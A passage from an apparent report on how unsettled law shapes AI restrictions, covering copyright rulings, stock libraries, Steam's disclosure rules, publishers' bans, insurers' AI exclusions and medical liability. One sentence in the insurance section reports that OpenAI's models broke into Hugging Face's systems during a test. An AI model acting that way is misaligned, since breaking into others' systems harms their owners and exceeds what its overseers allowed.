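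On the other side, the Copyright Alliance (2026) told Stein that the two California rulings were poor guides. It relied heavily on a 2023 Supreme Court decision about Andy Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, which Warhol based on a photograph. The Court held that the portrait's new artistic style did not justify licensing it to a magazine, because the photographer licensed her picture for the same purpose. The Alliance also argued that knowingly using pirated copies should weigh heavily against fair use.

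The Warhol argument should matter more to an image library than to a book publisher. A magazine editor who needs a picture of a storm can either license a photograph or generate an image to fill the same space on the page. A chatbot trained on novels can also write a novel, but it has many other uses that novels don't have.

Even a clear ruling from Stein would not end the wait. If he ruled at the start of 2027 and the loser appealed immediately, the New York appeal court, at its median pace, would decide in about May 2028. Williams (2026) wrote in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* on 5 November that American courts had not settled whether AI firms may train on copyrighted work.

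### Two answers in Europe

Getty Images, one of the largest suppliers of stock and news photographs, sued Stability AI in London in 2023 over the image generator Stable Diffusion. The case looked likely to settle whether UK law allows AI companies to train on copyrighted work without permission, but Getty withdrew its training claim at the very end of the proceedings because it could not prove that any relevant training had happened in the UK. According to the University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026), the outcome suggests that AI companies can avoid UK copyright law by training abroad.

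Getty still had a claim for secondary infringement, which covers importing or dealing in an infringing copy made elsewhere. It argued that the model itself was such a copy and that people in the UK could download it. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this claim on 4 November 2025 in the High Court's *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025). She found that Stable Diffusion's weights, the numbers it learned during training, did not store Getty's pictures. Sidley's *The UK’s First Copyright vs. AI Decision* (2025) quotes her finding that the model "has never consisted of or contained a copy" of them.

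Stability did lose on trade marks, because some of its models had produced pictures with Getty's watermarks. The law firm Mills & Reeve thinks the ruling on trade marks may be mainly of historical interest, since newer versions of Stable Diffusion screen for watermarks.

The judge allowed Getty to appeal on secondary infringement but refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. Getty took the point to the Court of Appeal in 2026. Even a win there would leave much unanswered, as the title of Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* indicates. Getty gave up its claim about training, so the appeal judges cannot decide it. Getty has a better chance of an answer on training in the United States, where it dropped its original suit in Delaware and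 filed again in California, according to Mills & Reeve.

One week after the London judgment, a Munich court reached nearly the opposite conclusion about models. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. The court held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics, that memorising them was itself a form of copying, and that OpenAI infringed again when ChatGPT reproduced them. It held OpenAI responsible, not the users who typed the prompts. OpenAI said it intended to appeal.

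GEMA won again in July 2026, this time against Suno, an American company whose software generates songs from written descriptions. The Munich court ordered Suno to pay damages (Rath, 2026, *Klage der Gema*). The court examined six songs and found infringement in the training, in the model itself, in offering the model to the public and in the songs it generated.

Suno's training took place in the United States. The location of the training had helped defeat Getty's case in London, but the Munich judges found that German law on royalty collectors entitled GEMA to a judgment in Germany. They applied American law to the copying in the United States and spent thirty pages on fair use. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), they also found that Suno had obtained the songs by bypassing YouTube's download restrictions.

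The two courts disagreed about models because they differed on what counts as a copy. The Munich court compared a model to a JPEG picture or an MP3 recording, which is accepted as a copy even though it discards some of the original and stores the rest as numbers. It reasoned that if a user can get a song back out of a model, the model contains the song. Judge Joanna Smith found that Stable Diffusion contains statistics learned from pictures, but not the pictures themselves. The evidence may partly explain the difference, because GEMA could show lyrics coming out almost word for word, which is harder to do with a photograph. A company that distributes the same model in both countries still has to deal with both rulings.

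The EU's top court may clarify some of the law. One of its advisers has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot gives answers that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The judges often follow such opinions but don't have to. The case concerns news articles, so even a firm ruling might not settle the law on pictures and music.

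### Who owns the output

American law has come closer to settling the question of ownership. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler challenged the US Copyright Office's requirement of human authorship over a picture that he said his machine alone had created, and he lost in two courts. The Supreme Court declined to hear his case in March 2026 (Mills, 2026, *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*). That refusal was not a ruling on the case, which was an extreme one because Thaler claimed no creative part in the picture.

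This matters a good deal to businesses that sell licences, such as photo libraries. If nobody owns the copyright in a picture, a customer could pay the library for it and a competitor could then copy it from the customer's website for free. The library might still earn something by saving customers the trouble of finding or making a suitable picture, but it would have no exclusive right to sell.

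Settling a legal question can therefore give a company more reason to keep refusing. Image libraries that were waiting to learn whether they could own AI pictures have mostly learned that they cannot, at least in the United States and for pictures that a person has not substantially worked on. Game stores have less reason to worry, because players buy the whole game. The developer will usually own the code, the human-written story and the arrangement of the parts, even if anyone may copy an AI-generated image used in the game, such as the wallpaper in a room.

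### Getty and the other image libraries

Getty stopped accepting AI-generated pictures in September 2022, before any court had heard a case about an image generator. Its chief executive, Craig Peters, cited "unaddressed rights issues" and said the ban would help protect customers from risks to their finances and reputations, according to Engadget's *Getty Images bans AI-generated art over copyright concerns*. Getty told contributors that there were open questions about copyright in the output and about the pictures developers had used for training.

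Peters said that the library held an "extremely limited" amount of AI content, so the ban affected little of it at first. Enforcing the ban was harder. Getty planned to create filters with an industry group that works on recording where pictures come from, and asked users to report anything that got through. Engadget noted that generated pictures were still easy to find on the site, and doubted that Getty would lift the ban unless it found a system guaranteed to produce legal ones.

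A year later, in September 2023, Getty released its own generator, built with the chip company Nvidia and trained on pictures from Getty's library that it had the right to use. Because the training pictures were licensed, Getty did not need a court ruling to answer the objection about training. It promised to pay contributors a share of the revenue and to indemnify customers. It did not add the generated pictures to the library for others to license. Getty was therefore selling the use of a tool, so it mattered less to the company that nobody might own the results.

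Getty was still refusing AI-generated submissions in 2025, even though it offered its own generator. One sensible legal explanation is that Getty knows what its own generator was trained on but cannot know this about the one a contributor used. Another possible explanation is commercial, since Getty had its own generator to sell and would have looked odd selling Stable Diffusion pictures while suing Stability AI over Stable Diffusion. A final American ruling that training is fair use would remove one of the reasons Getty gave in 2022, but not these commercial ones.

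Adobe's stock library began accepting AI-generated pictures in December 2022, less than three months after Getty banned them, as long as contributors labelled them and had the necessary rights. Adobe was developing its own image generators and sells software to people who use such tools, so it had more to gain than Getty from accepting the pictures. The two companies faced much the same legal uncertainty, so that uncertainty alone can't explain why only Getty banned them.

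Stocksy, a smaller library, refuses generated images and presents its collection as the work of human artists. It is a cooperative owned by the photographers and film-makers who supply it, and they would have to compete with any generated images it accepted. A ruling that such images were lawful would increase that competition, so it seems unlikely to persuade them to lift the ban.

### How Steam moved from proof to disclosure

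Valve's restriction on Steam became public in mid-2023, when a developer complained online that the store had rejected a game with some obviously AI-generated artwork. Valve had asked the developer to confirm that they owned the rights to everything in the data used to train the generator. Hardly anyone could have done so, because the popular generators had been trained on huge numbers of pictures from the web, and their users couldn't find out which ones, let alone buy the rights. Gizmodo judged in *Valve All But Bans Steam Games From Using AI-Generated Content* that the policy could easily amount to a blanket ban.

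Valve spokesperson Kaci Boyle denied that the company wanted to discourage AI. She told Gizmodo that there was "some legal uncertainty relating to data used to train AI models" and that Valve's review process reflected current law, "not an added layer of our opinion". She said the process would change as laws and policies did. This is about as explicit as a temporary restriction gets, although Valve named no case, statute or date that would trigger a change.

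Valve asked for more than current law required. No court had held that a store needs the rights to a generator's training data before it can sell a game with generated artwork. Valve was guarding against the risk that a court might one day rule this way, or that some of the artwork might copy a protected picture.

On 9 January 2024, just over six months after the refusals became public, Valve announced that it would accept the great majority of games made with AI. Developers now had to say how they used AI. They had to promise that content generated in advance, such as artwork, was neither illegal nor infringing. For content generated during play, they had to make the same promise and describe their safeguards to prevent illegal output. Valve published much of this information on each game's page and gave players a way to report illegal content. It still refused sexual content generated during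 play.

The law had changed very little by then. No American court had decided whether training a generative model was fair use, and the first rulings on that question came nearly a year and a half later. The trial judge in the Ross case had considered fair use in September 2023 but left most of the question to a jury. The *New York Times* had sued OpenAI in the last week of December, which if anything made the legal position more uncertain. EU negotiators had reached a political deal on the AI Act that month, but it was not yet law and would not have settled whether a game store could sell generated artwork.

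Two smaller rulings may have been more relevant to Valve. In October 2023, the judge in a case artists had brought against Stability AI and other companies doubted that every picture a generator produced infringed copyright just because the generator had been trained on protected pictures. The artists would probably have to show that the output resembled their work. In November, Chhabria took the same view of text in the Meta case. If other courts agreed, a store would mainly have to worry about individual pictures that copied something, rather than the whole training set.

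Trial judges made these rulings early, before hearing the evidence, and the artists later revived parts of their case. Valve did not cite the rulings. Its announcement described AI as "legally murky" and said the company had spent the intervening months learning about the technology and talking to developers. Valve probably found a way to manage the legal uncertainty before anyone resolved it.

Valve stopped requiring developers to prove they had rights that they could not possibly document. Instead, developers now declare that their content doesn't infringe, and Valve can hold them to it. That moves some of the risk to the developers. But many Steam games are made by one or two people who could not pay a large judgment whatever they had promised, so Valve must also have been willing to carry more of the risk itself. It also kept the power to reject games over training data, as Clyde & Co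 warned developers in 2025.

Valve narrowed the disclosure rule in January 2026. It now covers AI content that players see, hear or read, such as artwork, sound, story and translation, including on the game's store page and in its marketing. Developers don't have to disclose tools that only make their work more efficient. For example, they must disclose dialogue written with an AI assistant, but not the use of one to find bugs. The change suggests that the rule had come to be mainly about informing customers. If Valve had still been chiefly worried about unlawful training, it would have had some reason to ask about code too, since copyright owners have also sued over models trained on code.

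AI content has since become common on Steam. Developers disclosed it in 49.9% of games released in October 2026, up from 1.7% in January 2024, according to a community analysis of 63,600 releases reported in CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026). The analysis covers 34 months, an average of about 1,870 releases a month. If October 2026 had a typical number of releases, developers disclosed AI content in over 900 new games that month, compared with around 30 at the January 2024 rate.

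The starting figure is probably too low. Valve announced the rule on 9 January, so some of that month's games came out earlier, and many others must have been reviewed under the old rule. Developers also report their own AI use, and some will not disclose it because many players dislike AI. The figures count games, not sales, so they would be the same even if hardly anyone bought the AI-made half. The narrower form should have reduced disclosures during 2026, which makes the rise more striking.

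None of this shows that the 2023 restriction held back hundreds of games a month, because image, voice and text generators improved greatly between 2024 and 2026, and most of those games could not have existed in the same form when Valve was refusing them. But keeping the restriction would have excluded more games every month. By late 2026, a store that insisted on proof of rights to the training data might have had to turn away half of its new releases.

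### Springer Nature's two reasons

Academic publishers had a different worry, that readers would be unable to trust scientific images to show something real. Springer Nature's journal *Nature* announced in June 2023 that it would not publish photographs, videos or illustrations made wholly or partly with generative AI, except in articles about AI. Its editorial called this ultimately "a question of integrity", because editors and readers need to know where an image came from to check it, and the generators of the time did not provide that information. The editorial also objected that developers trained their systems on protected work without permission, and raised concerns about privacy and false information.

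Springer Nature's policy for its journals gave more weight to the law. It described the legal issues around AI-generated images as "broadly unresolved" and said the journals could not permit such images while that was the case. As worded, the policy is a temporary ban tied to those legal issues, whereas the editorial reads more like a lasting rule about evidence.

The policy's exceptions suggest that both copyright and research integrity influenced it. Journals could use AI images from agencies under contract with Springer Nature if the agencies had made them in a legally acceptable way, a condition that addresses copyright but not accuracy. Another exception covered tools built on specific scientific data that others could attribute and check, as long as authors respected copyright and the terms of use. This exception was clearly meant mainly to protect integrity. A generated cover illustration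 of a black hole would mostly raise the legal problem, while a generated microscope image presented as an experimental result would be unacceptable even if the generator were legal.

Springer Nature's guidance page still described the legal issues as unresolved in early 2026. By November 2026 the clause was gone, but the answer on AI images was still "Generally no". An editor may have cut the clause to shorten the page without anyone reconsidering the policy, so its removal doesn't show that the publisher now regards the law as settled and has kept the ban for reasons of integrity. The law was still unsettled, as the Munich and London courts disagreed and the New York judge had yet to rule.

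The page where many authors will look for the ban no longer bases it on the legal clause. An author who reads the page today learns of the ban but not of any legal event that might change it.

### Bans that courts are unlikely to end

The online music store Bandcamp banned AI music in January 2026. There was already a good deal of case law to cite, but Bandcamp instead said that it wanted musicians to keep making music and fans to be confident that a human had made what they found there. The rule excludes music and audio generated "wholly or in substantial part" by AI, so a musician who uses an AI tool to remove background noise should not be affected. Bandcamp also reserved the right to remove music that it suspects of being AI-generated.

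Bandcamp's policy does address copyright. It forbids using AI to imitate other artists and links this to existing rules on impersonation and infringement. But Bandcamp did not say that it was waiting for a court or a legislature, so the main ban is not a hold until the law is settled. GEMA's victory over Suno six months later gave Bandcamp a legal argument it had not needed, because fans who wanted music by human beings would have wanted it whatever the decision.

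Book publishers can have both legal and ethical reasons for a single rule. Paizo, which publishes the Pathfinder fantasy game books, announced in March 2023 that it would require human authorship in its contracts with writers and artists. It cited ethical and legal problems with AI programs and the threat to the livelihoods of the people it works with. It said it would keep its brands away from AI while the ethical and legal circumstances remained "murky and undefined".

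Paizo's restriction is meant to last until both the legal and the ethical circumstances are clear. A Supreme Court ruling could clear up the legal circumstances at once, but no court can decide when the ethical ones are clear, and a ruling in favour of the AI developers would probably make illustrators more worried about their livelihoods. Paizo would have to decide for itself whether its condition had been met.

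## Insurers that exclude AI from liability policies

Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording for excluding AI from liability policies, which companies might otherwise expect to cover some of what goes wrong with an AI product. Insurers that use this wording are limiting their own coverage because nobody yet knows what courts will make their customers pay. The standard exclusions contain no condition that would end them, but most business policies last a year, so an insurer can reconsider at each renewal.

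### What an old policy covers by silence

Most businesses buy commercial general liability insurance, which covers lawsuits over certain kinds of harm. The standard American policy has two main parts. Coverage A is for bodily injury and property damage, such as a customer's broken leg or a fire that spreads next door. Coverage B is for "personal and advertising injury", which, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM, traditionally includes defamation, invasion of privacy and the misuse of someone else's advertising ideas. The insurer also pays for the business's lawyers, who can cost more than the damages.

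A liability policy covers the kinds of harm it lists unless an exclusion removes them. Suppose a hardware shop's chatbot gives a customer bad advice about a ladder and he falls. If the shop has an old policy that covers bodily injury and doesn't mention chatbots, the insurer would probably have to pay. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*).

The trade publisher PropertyCasualty360 (2025) says the new exclusions clarify that standard policies were never written with generative AI in mind, but also warns that adding one will generally reduce a customer's cover. Both can be true because insurers may never have meant to cover AI, but courts go by the policy's wording and interpret exclusions narrowly and against the insurer.

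### Why an insurer would rather exclude than charge more

Insurers have no record of AI losses comparable to the millions of past crashes they use to price car insurance, and the known AI losses vary enormously. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists both an 812 Canadian dollar loss over Air Canada's chatbot and Anthropic's $1.5bn copyright settlement. An insurer could predict very little about next year's claims from an average of such losses.

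Insurers do have counts of lawsuits. The insurance broker Gallagher reported that AI lawsuits rose by 978% from 2021 to 2025, and by 137% between 2024 and 2025. Carrier Management notes that the figures come from Testudo, a company that tracks US lawsuits over generative AI and also insures businesses against them. CSIS describes the 978% as growth in the cumulative total, which can never fall. The final total was nearly eleven times the 2021 total, which was probably tiny because ChatGPT had not yet been released. CSIS also cites a separate Wolfe Research estimate that US businesses faced about 800 AI-related consumer lawsuits in 2025, up 140% in a year.

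Neither count shows what insurers paid. Patent claims made up 11.9% of the cases in Gallagher's figures, and copyright claims made up 11.2%. The standard general liability policy already excludes patent claims and most copyright claims. In October 2026, John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, described "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

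Insurers also struggle to tell careful customers from careless ones, because they usually cannot see which AI tools a company uses, what it uses them for, or whether anyone checks the results. If an insurer charges everyone the same, the cover will appeal most to the companies that take the greatest risks. In 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, applied nine standard tests of insurability to generative AI. It found three outright failures, and this problem was one of them.

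Another failure was the size of the largest possible loss. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated AI camera on a production line, which could pass an entire faulty batch and lead to thousands of identical claims instead of one. A fault in a widely used AI model could likewise lead to claims across thousands of unrelated companies.

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance every year of losing $1m because of AI. On average, the insurer pays $100m a year. If the losses are independent, about 100 customers will claim in a typical year and very rarely more than 130, so a premium of $13,000 each will almost always be enough. But if all the customers rely on one model, which has a 1% chance each year of failing them all at once, the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $10bn in a bad one. The average is still $100m a year, but the insurer would need 77 years of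 premiums to pay for one bad year.

Real customers use several different models, and a fault in one model would not harm everyone who used it. The risk therefore lies somewhere between these two cases, but insurers don't know where. The companies in the earlier examples considered only expected profit, but an insurer must also be able to survive its worst year.

Insurers also benefit from waiting. General liability policies usually cover injuries that happen during the policy year, even if the victim sues much later. An insurer that covers AI in 2026 therefore cannot withdraw that cover after an expensive court ruling in 2029. An insurer that excludes AI in 2026 can still start covering it in 2027.

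### Verisk's three forms and Berkley's wider exclusion

Verisk, a data company, owns the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard wording for American insurers. Roughly 82% of US property and casualty policies are based on ISO forms, according to a law firm's estimate in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. ISO's three AI exclusions are optional endorsements, pages an insurer can attach to a policy to change it. W.R. Berkley, a large American insurer, wrote its own, much wider exclusion.

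| Exclusion | Policies it changes | Claims it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI |
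| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary liability | Any claim arising out of actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI |

CG 35 08 changes policies that cover harm from goods a company has sold or work it has finished, such as a roof that collapses a year after the builders leave.

All three ISO forms share one definition of generative AI. ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, defines it as any "machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content or responses, including text, images, audio, video or code. The word "responses" could make this very broad. Lyons's faulty camera, for example, only passes or fails products. An insurer might argue that "pass" is a response, while the manufacturer would answer that a form about generative AI doesn't apply to a camera that generates nothing.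 The standard exclusion therefore may not apply to the camera, even though the example shows why insurers worry about AI.

The forms also don't specify whose use of AI they exclude. A builder could lose cover because a subcontractor used a chatbot, even if the builder had never used one.

Most disputes will probably be over the phrase "arising out of". *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a contractor who uses AI for only one estimate on a job. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply, however small the AI's part in the job. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* warns that the wording may apply even when AI is only one of several causes. Some insurers use broader wording. The law firm Haynes Boone quotes a policy that excludes claims "in any way involving" the customer's actual or alleged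 use of generative AI. The firm advises customers to negotiate.

Customers can reasonably reply that courts have refused to apply such phrases to every claim with a remote connection to the excluded conduct, as the legal blog Policyholder Pulse points out. Courts have found coverage where the injury could have happened without that conduct. If the contractor's estimate was wrong because of a mistake in the client's own measurements, a human estimator would have made the same error, and a court might well make the insurer pay.

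Berkley's exclusion is for three other kinds of policy. Directors' and officers' insurance pays when shareholders or others sue a company's managers, professional liability insurance covers claims over bad advice or work, and fiduciary insurance protects the people who run staff benefit plans. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* quotes the clause as applying to AI use "by any person or entity". The clause defines AI to include any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions (Jones Day, 2026). That definition would clearly include the camera and probably a bank's credit-scoring software.

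CSIS points out that the exclusion applies even to "alleged" use of AI, so an insurer can invoke it if a claimant merely asserts that AI was involved. It also applies if the customer fails to spot AI-made content from someone else, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). An accountant who relied on a client's forged invoice might be covered if the client forged it by hand, but not if the client used an image generator.

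A company can have both kinds of exclusion at once. If shareholders accuse its directors of exaggerating what its AI can do, ISO's forms make no difference, because general liability insurance doesn't cover such claims. But Berkley's clause would remove the cover the directors were relying on.

### One advertisement, with and without the form

Suppose a furniture shop asks a chatbot to write an advertisement. The advertisement uses a rival's brand name to describe a sofa and ends with a line very close to the rival's slogan. The rival sues over both. The shop spends $150,000 on lawyers and settles for $250,000, of which $100,000 is for the brand name and $150,000 is for the slogan.

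The standard policy already excludes ordinary trade mark infringement, so the insurer would never have paid the $100,000. But the policy covers using someone else's slogan, infringing copyright or imitating a product's distinctive look in an advertisement. In most states, an insurer that has to defend one part of a lawsuit has to defend all of it. Without an AI exclusion, the insurer therefore pays $300,000 and the shop pays $100,000.

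If CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 is attached to the policy, the shop pays the whole $400,000. CG 35 08 would make no difference, because it removes only coverage for bodily injury and property damage. If the rival had sued over the brand name alone, none of the forms would have mattered, because the old policy didn't cover that claim.

The shop could argue that a human copywriter might have come up with the same slogan. That argument would be weak if the chatbot had invented the slogan, but much stronger if an employee had written it and used the chatbot only to correct the spelling. The chatbot's supplier probably wouldn't cover the claim, as the indemnities from OpenAI and Microsoft exclude trade mark claims.

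### How many insurers use the exclusions

Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the AI exclusion forms, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM, said no leading case had shown how courts would interpret AI exclusions.

Most of the later figures count filings with state regulators, which insurers generally have to make before they can use a new form. Rosanes (2026) reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace for contractors, found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by 31 July 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force. Rosanes's article, published three weeks later as *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, describes those 2,369 filings as policies in its headline. An insurer that has cleared a form in forty states may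 have forty records without having added the exclusion to any policy.

Some insurers file exclusion forms they may never use. AIG has said it has no current plans to apply the exclusion it filed, according to CSIS. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the insurance agents' association Big "I", calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool" that an insurer may keep for its riskiest customers. About 40% of the AI exclusions in its data were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after a customer's main policy runs out. A company could therefore keep AI cover under its main policy but lose its protection against a very large claim.

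Regulators have rarely refused requests to exclude AI. Big “I” puts outright refusals at under 1%. Reasons included overly broad wording, missing definitions of generative AI and conflicts with new state AI laws. The news site The Information reported in April that regulators had approved more than 80% of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers, while Big “I” gives an approval rate of just over 41% for filings between January and 21 April. The two figures may cover different filings, and many of the filings behind the lower figure may still have been awaiting a decision.

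*Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* quotes a lawyer who expects the 2026 renewals to give the first real indication of what insurers have done with these permissions. It also reports that Gallagher had begun to see the exclusions in general liability policies. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that in September most insurers still neither explicitly covered nor excluded AI. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies. None of these accounts gives the share of policies that exclude AI.

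Adoption seems to have been slower than some people predicted. Before the forms took effect, Testudo's co-founder George Lewin-Smith said in Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* that he believed 95% of insurers would use them immediately. His company sells cover to businesses that lose theirs, so he had some reason to hope for wide adoption.

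Competition may be discouraging insurers from excluding AI, because a customer can move to a rival whose policy has no exclusion. Large brokers have also objected. Doyle said that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty", and his colleague Nick Studer argued that insurers will find it impossible to separate AI from the other causes of a loss. That seems right for offices where people use AI in most of their work. If staff use a chatbot on nearly every document, an exclusion for claims arising out of AI could remove most of the coverage the customer thought it had bought.

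### Whether exclusions make customers more cautious

In the earlier example of an AI feature with a 30% chance of a $50m bill, a supplier's indemnity could lead the company to launch instead of waiting. An old policy that paid $25m of the bill because it didn't mention AI would have the same effect. If the insurer then excluded AI, the company would go back to waiting.

The company would also wait if the insurer kept the cover but charged its average cost of $7.5m. The old policy encouraged the launch only because the insurer had not priced the AI risk. Some of the caution that exclusions cause would therefore have appeared earlier if insurers had priced the risk correctly. A company that dislikes risk might still buy the cover at full price, but an exclusion removes that choice unless another insurer offers the cover.

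Contracts can spread the effect of these exclusions because, as CSIS notes, business customers routinely refuse to work with suppliers who can't prove they have the relevant insurance. Gallagher warns construction companies that an AI exclusion may affect their bids and their eligibility for public work. To be sure of its cover, a builder would have to keep AI out of every estimate and drawing, and get its subcontractors to do the same.

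Companies have shown little sign so far of cutting their AI use because of these exclusions. CSIS argues that many businesses are effectively prohibited from doing what they cannot insure, and predicts that exclusions will slow the adoption of AI. Its main example is the 2012 sanctions that cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Those tankers needed insurance to dock at nearly all major oil ports, so Iran's exports fell sharply. But companies don't generally need insurance to use a chatbot, so they can keep using one and bear the risk themselves.

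Many companies may be using AI without knowing that their liability policies exclude it. Lucas says most brokers' clients haven't checked their cover for AI, and an exclusion can't make a company cautious if nobody there has read it. In a survey of more than 1,000 leaders in the contracting trades, cited by Rosanes, 38% reported a measurable business impact from AI in 2026, up from 17% the year before. The exclusions didn't stop AI use from growing, though it might have grown faster without them.

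### Insurers that sell AI cover

While some insurers were filing exclusions, others were confirming or adding cover for AI. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026, according to CSIS. Beazley confirmed in September that its cyber and technology policies cover AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026). Beazley's underwriters now ask customers how they govern their use of AI before agreeing to insure them.

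Specialist policies deal with missing loss data in different ways. Munich Re, which has sold AI cover since 2018, agrees a performance target with the customer. They might agree, for example, that a mortgage-screening tool should get no more than 2% of applications wrong, and Munich Re would pay if the error rate were higher. Munich Re can test the tool beforehand, so it doesn't need decades of claims data from other companies.

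Testudo relies on its lawsuit records instead, and promises not to put customers through lengthy audits. Its policy was designed to cover financial loss, infringement, defamation, injury and property damage caused by AI output. It insures companies that use other people's AI systems, but not those that sell AI products or customise models for particular uses. By contrast, an endorsement AXA XL launched in 2024 covers companies that develop or run their own generative models, but not those that use services such as ChatGPT. A company that both customises a model and uses ChatGPT might therefore need two insurers.

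Testudo's policy is "claims-made", so it covers only claims brought while the policy is running. This suits an insurer that is unsure about the law. If a court makes an expensive ruling, Testudo can raise its price or withdraw before the next year's claims arrive, whereas a general liability insurer may still owe money for injuries that happened years earlier.

PYMNTS reports that these policies have limits of $2m to $50m and premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year. Those limits may be enough for the furniture shop, but they would cover little of a leading AI developer's risk. OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300m for new AI risks in 2025, a fifth of what Anthropic paid in its book settlement.

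Rosanes found that in August 2026 small contractors could not buy replacement cover from an "admitted" insurer, meaning one that is licensed by a state and uses policy forms the state regulates. They would have to buy it from less regulated insurers, whose customers are usually not protected by the state fund that pays claims when an admitted insurer fails.

Surveys suggest strong demand. In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, more than 90% wanted cover for AI risks and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it, though this is little evidence of whether 10% would be enough for insurers.

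CSIS reports that Verisk confirmed on 10 July 2026 that it was drafting further exclusions, these for AI agents, which can act without a person approving each step. Eleven days later, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test.

### What happened with pollution and cyber risks

Insurers have withdrawn from unfamiliar risks before. Chubb's chief executive, Evan Greenberg, thinks insurers can approach AI as they did earlier emerging risks (Hemenway, 2026, *Chubb CEO Greenberg*). Pollution and cyber attacks are probably the closest comparisons.

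American insurers began limiting pollution cover in the early 1970s, with a clause that still covered "sudden and accidental" releases. Courts disagreed for years about whether "sudden" meant quick or merely unexpected. In the mid-1980s, insurers replaced the clause with a much broader one, known as the absolute pollution exclusion, but disputes continued. In 1997, the Illinois Supreme Court held that the new exclusion did not apply to carbon monoxide from a faulty furnace, because it was meant for traditional environmental pollution. AI exclusions could follow a similar course, with courts asking whether a claim is about AI or about an ordinary accident in which someone was using it.

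Pollution cover did return, but mostly as separate policies. A factory owner can buy pollution insurance for a named site, usually after the insurer has assessed it and on a claims-made basis. General liability policies still exclude most pollution.

Cyber insurance took about twenty years to become mainstream. Insurers sold narrow policies with low limits in the late 1990s, and ISO added exclusions for electronic data and cyber losses to general liability policies over the next two decades. Large breaches at companies such as Target and Equifax between 2013 and 2017 gave insurers the loss data they needed, and separate cyber policies grew into a multibillion-dollar annual market.

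The first cyber policies came before most of the cyber exclusions, although people often describe the exclusions as coming first. Rosanes notes that businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance when ISO changed the standard policy. Specialist AI cover also existed before ISO's AI forms, but the market was still small, and contractors could not get this cover from admitted insurers. A company that loses its AI cover in 2026 may therefore have fewer places to buy a replacement than one that lost its cyber cover.

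The return of cyber cover did not necessarily make companies safer. CSIS cites a 2025 study by the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity researcher Josephine Wolff, who concluded that insurers had competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better security. The insurers set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped to finance criminals.

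Insurers may bring back AI cover with more conditions. The analysts whose filing data Big “I” reported expect some AI exclusions to be blanket and others to restore cover for AI use that the customer has disclosed and the insurer can audit. To qualify for that cover, a company would first have to find out where its staff use AI.

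## Hospitals and health apps facing unclear malpractice and licensing rules

When an AI tool contributes to a patient's injury, it is often unclear who has to pay, because courts have decided very few such cases. Hospitals have still adopted AI quickly. They have blocked some uses, but more often they have set conditions.

### Who pays for a medical error

*Algorithmic Authority and the Clinical Standard of Care* (2026) describes three parties that an injured patient may have a claim against, each under a different body of law. The doctor is liable for malpractice if the treatment fell below the standard of care. The hospital may be vicariously liable, meaning legally responsible for the negligence of people working for it. The company that made the software may be liable for a defective product.

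The risk now falls mostly on doctors and hospitals. Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI says health care providers in most US states remain liable when they use an AI tool (quoted in Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). Software companies can use their contracts to keep liability with providers. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama lawsuit over a death that followed the use of a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

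The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' group, wants to change this. In October 2026 it published a framework that divides responsibility among doctors, developers and health systems. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also criticizes the indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts. In November the AMA called for laws to protect doctors who use AI products as intended. It thinks a hospital that requires its doctors to use a particular product should be liable for the product's harmful errors.

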